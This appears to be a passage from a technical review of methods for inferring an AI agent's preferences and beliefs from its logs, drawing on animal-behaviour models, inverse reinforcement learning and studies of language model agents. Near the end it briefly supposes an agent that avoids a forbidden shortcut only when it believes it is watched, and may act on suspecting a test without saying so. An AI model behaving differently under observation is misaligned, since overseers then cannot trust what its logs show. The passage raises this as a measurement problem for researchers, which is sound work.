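Several logs from each agent can show whether a preference is lasting or comes from a temporary mode. A lasting preference reappears in each of an agent's logs, whereas a temporary mode makes an agent's logs differ from one another about as much as they differ from other agents' logs. An operator can easily collect these logs by running the same agent repeatedly.

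The animal studies differ in how they treat variation between individuals. Klappstein and colleagues assume that all animals share the same parameters. Prima and colleagues fit each animal separately and then average the coefficients, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Their formula doesn't include variation between animals, so its standard errors may be too small. A random-effects model with modes would give each animal its own coefficients in each mode, but it needs long tracks from many animals.

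### Rewards that switch

Even within a mode, selection coefficients combine immediate rewards with later ones. To recover rewards, researchers give each mode its own reward function and replace the step selection function with the policy that reward implies, and the forward algorithm works as before.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) presents a version called hierarchical inverse Q-learning. It uses EM to estimate the mode at each step, then solves for each mode's reward separately. The policy is a softmax over ordinary Bellman values. Taking logs of the choice probabilities gives linear equations for the rewards. These equations can be solved directly, but they leave a constant undetermined in every state.

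They applied it to mice that had moved freely for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 positions and a single water port. Ten mice were short of water and ten were not. BIC favoured two modes for each group. The thirsty mice had a water mode that led straight to the port and a mode labelled "tired" that led back to the entrance. The water mode dominated early and the tired mode later. The mice with plenty of water had an exploring mode in place of the water mode. This difference is good evidence that the modes reflect something real, because the model had no information about which mice were thirsty.

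The same method left the number of modes less certain for nine mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. BIC supported either two or three modes, and the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret. In the first mode, the mice stayed with a spout that had given water and left one that hadn't, and they chose correctly 86 percent of the time. In the second, they chose at random after an error and were correct 64 percent of the time. In the third, they tended to switch sides regardless of the last result and were correct 56 percent of the time. Each state in this model included the last three choices and their results, so the policies could depend on recent history.

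Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let rewards depend on the animal's history and let its location affect its chance of switching modes. History matters in the labyrinth because a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so the value of visiting the port depended on how recently it had been there. Their method treats a sequence of recent positions as a single state, so the computation required grows quickly with the length of the sequence. Using two positions per state turns 127 states into 127², or 16,129.

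*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) avoids this growth by using a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of everything so far and gives a probability for each mode. The model was tested on 238 labyrinth paths of 500 steps. With three modes, the average log-likelihood of a held-out choice was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model, which is equivalent to giving the mouse's actual move a probability of 52 percent instead of 48 percent. With only one mode, the equivalent probability was 42 percent.

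The comparison probably makes the recurrent model look better than it is. In the labyrinth, the network receives the mouse's current action before it assigns the mode, so it can pick whichever mode best explains the action that the model is supposed to predict. This may also be why the score kept rising with more modes, from −0.59 with four to −0.52 with six, although Sheng and colleagues describe a plateau from four onwards. Held-out prediction is therefore a poor guide to the number of modes here. Of two studies of thirsty mice in the same labyrinth, one settled on two modes and the other on three.

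The recurrent model's memory made only a modest difference in a simulation where the truth was known. An agent on a grid grew more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier, so its chance of switching depended on how many times it had hit one. The recurrent model recovered the value of each state slightly better than hierarchical inverse Q-learning, with errors of 2.40 against 2.51 while the agent pursued its goal and 5.60 against 6.12 after it gave up. The first gap is well within the variation between test runs, and the second is slightly larger than that variation.

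Sheng and colleagues also analysed recordings of a robot arm handling objects. With four modes, the model divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. The score rose from −2.52 with one mode to −0.82 with six, without levelling off, but the researchers chose four because further modes were too brief to name. People were operating the arm by remote control, so the modes are phases of human behaviour. No published study appears to have fitted switching rewards to the log of a language model agent.

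Preferences can also drift without switching. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives, while the rewards of mice learning a labyrinth changed gradually. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) mixes several patterns of behaviour in proportions that change over time, but it can recover rewards only when the states are discrete. If an analyst fits two modes to a steady drift, the result will look like a single switch somewhere in the middle.

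### What a mode would be in an agent's log

Suppose a coding agent opens many new files while it is looking for a bug and avoids opening any while it is fixing one. A pooled coefficient for opening files could be near zero, as the one for forest was. The subtask is the mode here, but the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a user's request, could have the same effect. So could truncation, where the software drops the oldest part of the agent's record because the record has grown too long for the model to read.

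| Possible mode | Can the log record it? | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | partly, if the agent writes down a plan or the software assigns the steps | when a search succeeds or the tests pass |
| System prompt | yes, for the operator; often not for an outsider | usually only between runs |
| Truncated context | yes, if the software saves the exact text sent to the model | when the text reaches a length limit |
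| Model version | yes, if the provider identifies every update | on a particular date, seldom back again |

Recording the mode is much better than inferring it, because the analyst can then fit separate coefficients for each system prompt or model version without guessing how many modes there are. If the log records the mode at only some steps, a hidden Markov model can treat those as known and infer the others. The analyst may also need to measure the reference policy separately for each mode, because a system prompt that forbids web searches, for example, changes what the agent would do by default.

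Most of these modes don't follow a Markov chain. In a chain with a constant probability of leaving a mode, the most common duration is one step, even if the average is ten. Such a chain also can't represent a deadline. If truncation always happens at step 50, a chain with the right average would place it within the first 25 steps about 40 percent of the time. A new model version usually replaces the old one permanently, whereas a standard chain allows a return. An agent may also abandon an approach after several failed tests, in which case the switch depends on a count, as with the simulated agent's barriers.

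Sometimes the chain works well enough anyway. Prima and colleagues fitted a model with constant transition probabilities to simulated foragers whose mode depended on whether they were on a patch of food and, in one case, on whether a predator was near. In at least 97 percent of random pairs of one travelling step and one encamped step, the model gave the travelling step the higher probability of being in the travelling mode. This fell to between 75 and 79 percent in a different simulation, in which foragers remembered where they had found food. The modes in these tests also differed clearly in speed, which made them easier to detect, whereas a coding agent's modes may have no such outward difference.

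When the cause of a switch is in the log, the analyst can let the transition probabilities depend on it, as Klappstein and colleagues did with the time of day. For a coding agent, natural variables to use would be the length of the text and the latest test result. Florko and colleagues mention another option, a semi-Markov model, in which the analyst specifies how long each mode tends to last. Either approach is easier to interpret than a recurrent network, which may predict the switches without showing what caused them.

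Rerunning the agent from saved points tests for modes more directly. If the mode depends on text the agent has already read, every run restarted from the same point begins in the same mode. An agent that switches between β = 2 and β = −2 would then choose the feature 88 percent of the time from some points and 12 percent from others, while an indifferent agent would choose it about 50 percent of the time from every point. A hundred restarts from each point would be more than enough to distinguish the two agents. The test fails if the agent settles on a mode at random after the restart, for example in the reasoning it writes before it acts.

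## When beliefs, memory and reasoning are unobserved

Restarting an agent from a saved point restores everything it had read, including any text missing from the analyst's log. That text can matter a great deal, because the agent's actions show only the combined effect of what it believes and what it wants.

Suppose an AI doctor must either treat a patient or send the patient home, and it is indifferent between the two. It believes the patient has a 0.2 chance of being ill. Sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.2 times the loss from a missed case, and treating has an expected loss of 0.8 times the loss from a false alarm. Because the agent is indifferent, these are equal, so it weighs a missed case 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as heavily as a false alarm. An analyst who assumes the agent believed the chance of illness was 0.5 will infer equal weights, and may report that the agent is careless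 about missed cases.

Watching more patients doesn't help if the analyst is wrong about the beliefs in a consistent way. Let a missed case cost 4 and a false alarm cost 1, with τ = 1. If the agent believes that a patient is ill with probability p, the log-odds that it treats the patient are

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

Suppose the agent underestimates every risk by half, so that p = q/2, where q is the true risk. The log-odds become 2.5q − 1. An agent with accurate beliefs and costs of 1.5 and 1 would have the same log-odds for every patient, so an analyst who assumes accurate beliefs will fit the data perfectly but infer the wrong costs. The mistake appears only when someone corrects the agent. At a true risk of 0.4, the agent treats half the time. If someone tells it the correct risk, it will treat 73 percent of the time, but the analyst's model predicts no change.

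An agent's unobserved memory can also mislead an analyst. A coding agent that has already searched a folder and found nothing useful has no reason to search it again. If the log begins after that search, the agent will seem to dislike the folder.

### Fitting beliefs and rewards together

One response is to estimate the agent's beliefs and rewards from the same log. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an agent acts sensibly on assumptions about the world that may be wrong. They tested this on a simulated animal foraging at two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random inside each box, out of sight, and a colour on the box gave an unreliable hint about whether food was there. The animal had to press a button to open a box, and both pressing and travelling reduced its reward.

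The forager's belief is the probability it gives to food being in each box. It revises this belief after every colour and every press using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The fit uses expectation-maximization, as some fits of behavioural modes do, but the hidden state is now a belief:

1. Guess the forager's costs and its assumptions, such as how often food appears.
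2. Work out the action values that these imply for each possible belief, and turn them into choice probabilities with a softmax.
3. Use the logged colours, rewards and actions to calculate how likely the forager was to hold each belief at each step.
4. Adjust the costs and assumptions to make the log more probable, and repeat.

The timing of the presses alone can't separate the forager's beliefs from its cost of pressing. Suppose a simpler forager ignores the future, values food at 1, and presses whenever its believed chance of food exceeds the cost of pressing. After emptying a box, it waits two steps before pressing again. If it thinks food returns with probability 0.2 per step and then stays, its belief is 0.2 after one step and 0.36 after two, so the cost of pressing must be between 0.2 and 0.36. If it thinks the probability is 0.1, the same wait implies a cost between 0.1 and 0.19. The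 colours help separate the two because they change the forager's belief from moment to moment while the cost of pressing stays the same.

With 5,000 steps of data, Wu and colleagues approximately recovered the simulated forager's assumptions and costs. The fitted forager was too optimistic about finding food, but its cost for pressing the button was also too high, which seems to have kept it from pressing too often. A new simulation with the fitted values behaved much like the original, so a good match in behaviour doesn't show that the method has separated beliefs from costs correctly.

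The method also relies on strong assumptions. The agent must know how the task is structured, even if it has the wrong parameter values. It must update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose nearly optimally given those beliefs, and the analyst must see every cue that the agent saw. For a language model agent, complete logs could give the analyst those cues. The assumption that the agent knows the task's structure is much harder to meet, because nobody can list all the situations that a coding agent might think it is in.

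*Belief dynamics extraction* (Kumar and Pitkow, 2019) avoids specifying the task by fitting a flexible model of hidden states to the behaviour of macaques that pressed levers on two food boxes. Some clusters of states matched periods of expectant waiting. These states are closer to behavioural modes than to beliefs. They can't be combined with a reward to predict a choice, because they don't specify what the animal believes, such as "food is probably in box 1".

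Another approach is to learn an agent's beliefs from tasks where its goal is known, then use those beliefs to infer its goal in a new task. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this for users who misunderstand what their own actions do. In a simulated grid world, maximum-entropy IRL recovered accurate rewards when it used the fitted beliefs about the effects of actions, but not when it assumed that the users understood their controls.

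A single known task is often not enough, because we could explain any behaviour in it by supposing the user believed that every action led straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore recommend using several tasks, which are easy to arrange for a language model. Suppose a coding agent runs a clean-up command that also deletes the backups. It may want the backups gone, or it may believe the command doesn't delete them. If it runs the same command in tasks that require the backups, the mistaken belief is more likely. This inference assumes that the agent adopts the goals it is given, and the runs in which an agent picked up a useless key cast some doubt on that assumption.

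### Asking a model what it believes

An analyst can also ask a language model for its beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical cases. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked them to diagnose it, dismiss it or defer the decision. The cases came from patient records on heart disease and diabetes, and from two sets of probabilities clinicians specified for childhood fever and infant crying.

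If p is the model's stated probability, the three options have these expected costs:

- diagnose: (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- dismiss: p × the cost of a missed case
- defer: a fixed cost

Yamin and colleagues used the negatives of these costs as utilities in a conditional logit and estimated the costs from the choices. As with the shopping models, only the ratios are meaningful. They then counted how often each model had chosen the option with the lowest cost according to these estimates, and repeated the count using the costs that the model reported when asked.

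| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for a specific case | Costs fitted to choices | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

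For three of the models, the fitted costs described the choices far better than the reported costs did. These models tended to overstate how much weight they gave to missed cases. For Llama, costs reported for a specific case did almost as well as the fitted ones. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because they are scored on the same choices they were fitted to. Some models also deferred nearly every case in some domains, and any costs that make deferring the lowest-cost option will match those choices, whatever they imply about missed cases and false alarms.

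The last column is harder to interpret. The researchers added each model's own earlier probability to the prompt, which gave no new information about the patient. The models deferred less and followed their implied costs more closely, but those costs had changed. The models may not have been using that probability before, or seeing a number may have made them less willing to defer.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the fitted costs and beliefs could predict the effect of changing a prompt. In one test, they told the models which costs to use, and predicted the improvement by replacing the fitted costs with the requested ones while keeping the beliefs fixed. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs implied by the models' choices under the new prompt. The increase shows that most of the error in the first prediction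 came from the models' failure to adopt the requested costs, though the second figure isn't a forecast because it depends on the choices it is meant to explain.

In the other test, the researchers told the models the correct probability of illness. If beliefs and preferences were separate, this would change the belief and leave the costs the same, as in correcting the AI doctor that underestimated every risk, and the analyst could calculate the new choices. Instead, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was −0.26, so the patients and models with the largest predicted gains tended, if anything, to show smaller actual gains. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers also let the costs change to match the new choices. With an explicit probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost.

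Because of this failure, an analyst can't assume that costs fitted under one prompt will still apply when another prompt corrects a belief. The models may still have preferences. They may not have used the stated probabilities when making the original choices, in which case the fitted costs were wrong from the start.

The researchers did check for errors in the stated probabilities. Random noise that shifted them by about 10 percent on average changed the main cost ratios by at most 2.5 percent. Asking for the probability in a prompt that specified costs also gave similar results. But neither check rules out a consistent gap between the probabilities a model states and those it acts on. The analyst who assumed the AI doctor's beliefs were accurate used probabilities that were all double those the doctor acted on, and got a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4.

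### Reading beliefs from internal activity

A model's internal activity may show what it represented when it made a choice. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs in which GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid it could see in full. For each decision, they compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to answer immediately.

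They estimated how much the model valued each state with what they call one-step inverse reinforcement learning:

P(a | s) = exp(g(s′ₐ)) / Σ_b exp(g(s′_b))

Here s′ₐ is the state that action a leads to. This has the form of a step selection function in which the four moves are equally accessible and g replaces β · x. But the features are measurements of the model's internal activity in each state, rather than properties such as the distance to the key. There are thousands of features and only 142 possible states, so the individual coefficients are not useful for working out what attracts the agent.

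On states left out of the fit, the method predicted 29.2 percent of the moves made before reasoning and 45.2 percent of those made after it. Guessing among four moves would be right 25 percent of the time. Okcu and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures directly, because the model favoured certain moves more heavily when it answered immediately. The method did much better when it was fitted to a route-planning program's moves using the same internal features. In a separate four-room grid, fitting it to the program's moves instead of the agent's raised accuracy from 45.4 to 96.0 percent. The features therefore contained enough information to rank moves well, but the agent's own moves didn't follow a ranking that the method could recover. Some of the difference is expected, since the agent chose its moves partly at random and the program did not.

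The researchers then used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. *Regret* is the value lost by making a particular move instead of the best one, and they split its average into two parts. Suppose the agent thinks it is in place A with probability 0.6 and in place B with probability 0.4. Going left is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, and going right is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The agent goes right, so its expected regret is 0.6:

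- Going left would have been worth 0.6 on average, compared with 0.4 for going right. The difference of 0.2 is the *belief–action gap*, the loss from not making the best move given the agent's beliefs.
- An agent that knew where it was could always get 1, compared with 0.6 for the best move without that knowledge. The difference of 0.4 is the *value of information*.

Average regret was 0.681 before reasoning and 0.582 after it. The belief–action gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, and the value of information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning apparently brought the agent's moves closer to what its estimated beliefs and values implied, even though those beliefs became less precise.

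This result depends on two uncertain estimates. If g is wrong, a perfectly consistent agent will seem to act against its beliefs, and a method that predicts less than half of the moves must be wrong fairly often. Some of the fall in the gap could come from a better fit after reasoning. The probes also became less accurate, finding the agent's exact position in 34.8 percent of cases before reasoning and 13.1 percent after it. The agent could see the whole grid both times, so it may not have become less sure of its position. The second set of probes read the last words of its reasoning, which may just contain less information about where it was.

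Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose a move. Okcu and colleagues tried to change the model's move by adding to its internal activity a direction associated with a different move. The model made the intended move in 3.6 percent of cases, as often as when they added a random direction. Direct questions have a similar limitation. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall but correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately. It may not have used that information when it chose to move.

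Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers paired a grid with reasoning from a different decision, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from that other decision, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move on that grid. The reasoning is therefore part of the agent's state, and very different situations will look identical in a log that records the grid but not the reasoning.

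The model changed its preferred move 682 times while reasoning, but the accuracy of its answers to six questions about the grid changed in only 14 of those cases. Most of the changes of mind were therefore not corrections of fact, and a record of the model's beliefs about the environment would miss whatever caused them.

### Information missing from the log

Omitting a feature can also produce an estimated preference that the agent doesn't have. Suppose a coding agent runs the tests 90 percent of the time when the user asks for them and 10 percent of the time otherwise, whatever the size of the file. Users ask for tests in 80 percent of tasks with large files and 20 percent of tasks with small ones. The agent then runs the tests for 74 percent of large files and 26 percent of small ones. If the log omits the users' requests, a conditional logit estimates a β of 2.09 for the effect of large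 files on running tests, even though file size doesn't affect the agent's choice.

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) ask how much information would have to be missing for apparently poor choices to have been good. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25 percent of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the log omits blood pressure, B appears to be better and a quarter of the choices look like mistakes.

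The method first fits one reward function to all the recorded episodes. It then keeps that function fixed and fits separate adjustments to the reward for each episode, with a penalty on their size. For example, an adjustment might make turning left more rewarding near a certain junction. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information could be missing.

One test of this measure used simulated travellers who followed hidden instructions about which way to turn. The average adjustment was 1.2 for one junction and 1.1 when a single instruction covered two junctions. It was 2.7 when the two junctions had independent instructions, as expected if the measure tracks the amount of hidden information. For real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care, the average was 13.7 when the method was given only the time, 13.6 when it was also given measurements that predicted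 little, and 5.6 when it was given the full record.

The adjustments raised the share of intensive care decisions that the model matched from 63 to 89 percent, even with the full record. That increase means little, because each episode's adjustments come from the choices they are meant to explain. The method also doesn't recover the missing information, and it assumes the decision-makers were nearly optimal. Language models usually choose partly at random, and this method could attribute that randomness to hidden information. Restarting the agent from saved points, as in the test for unrecorded modes, would help distinguish randomness from hidden information.

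### Hidden causes of both action and outcome

The problem is worse when the missing feature is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the choice of action and the result. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe drone footage of one car following another. The driver behind always keeps a good distance by accelerating whenever the front car isn't braking and holding back whenever it is. The front car brakes half the time, but the drone can't see its tail light.

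In the footage, the driver accelerates half the time and keeps a good distance either way. An IRL method that learned the consequences of actions from this footage would infer that accelerating and holding back were equally good, and that the attentive driver was indifferent between them. A car that chose at random would be consistent with that indifference but would keep a good distance only half the time. Bareinboim and colleagues calculate this loss for a policy that copies how often the driver accelerates, and warn that IRL can also fail under confounding, even when the expert is optimal.

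Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, note that IRL relies on observing everything the expert used to choose an action. They give a test, based on a causal diagram, for whether imitation is still possible when some of that information is unobserved.

Adding every available feature isn't safe either. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the example of a simulated robot ant finding its way through a maze. A compass reading depends on the ant's true heading and the wind, but doesn't influence the expert's actions. The reading still predicts the expert's turns, so an imitator learns to follow it and walks into walls when the wind changes. Methods that ignored these causal relations almost never succeeded. Two methods with IRL objectives reached 90 percent of the expert's success rate on average when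 they used only features chosen using a causal diagram.

An agent's log can contain features that the agent never sees. For example, monitoring software might add a risk score to each command. The score could predict the agent's choices very well, but its coefficient would not describe anything the agent was responding to.

The logged action may also differ from the agent's choice, for example if other software altered a command before running it. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) separate this kind of noise, which the expert can't see, from information that the expert used but the log omits. They remove the noise by predicting actions from events far enough in the past to be unrelated to it. This requires the noise to fade within a known number of steps and to add to the intended action,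 as a change in costs adds to an airline's fares, but it is unclear what adding noise to a written command would mean. The method also can't recover the information missing from the log.

The log may also omit an agent's suspicion that it is being tested. An agent that avoids a forbidden shortcut only when it thinks it is being watched can then seem to dislike the shortcut itself. Language models sometimes say that they suspect a test, but a model could also act on the suspicion without mentioning it.

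### Recovering beliefs and context

An analyst with access to the agent has four main ways to fill these gaps:

| Remedy | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Record the full context | the prompt, earlier messages, tool results and written reasoning | the agent may ignore text it has received, or rely on beliefs from training that appear nowhere in the text |
| Ask for beliefs | a probability that can go straight into the model of choice | the question may prompt a new judgement, or the agent may not report its belief accurately |
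| Probe internal activity | an estimate taken at the time of the choice | the analyst needs access to the model's internals, and the information found may not have affected the choice |
| Vary what the agent is told | evidence of which information changes its choices | the new information may also change its preferences, or reveal that it is in a test |

Recording the context is the natural first step, because it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour and the other remedies depend on knowing what the agent saw. It would have prevented the errors about the searched folder and the requested tests, but it wouldn't have revealed that the AI doctor underestimated every risk.

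An experimenter could find that out by telling the doctor that the risk is 0.2 in some cases and 0.4 in others. If the doctor treats 50 percent of the first group and 73 percent of the second, the log-odds of treatment are 0 and 1, and the only costs that fit are 4 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. To check those costs, the experimenter could add a third group with a stated risk of 0.6, where the log-odds should be 2 and the doctor should treat 88 percent of patients. A different result would suggest that the doctor doesn't use the stated risks as given, or that its costs change with them.

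However, this check would miss a change in costs that comes from mentioning a probability at all, whatever its value, such as the greater reluctance to defer in Yamin and colleagues' study. The experimenter could change a test result in the patient's file instead of stating a probability, but the analyst would then have to estimate what the doctor concluded from that result.
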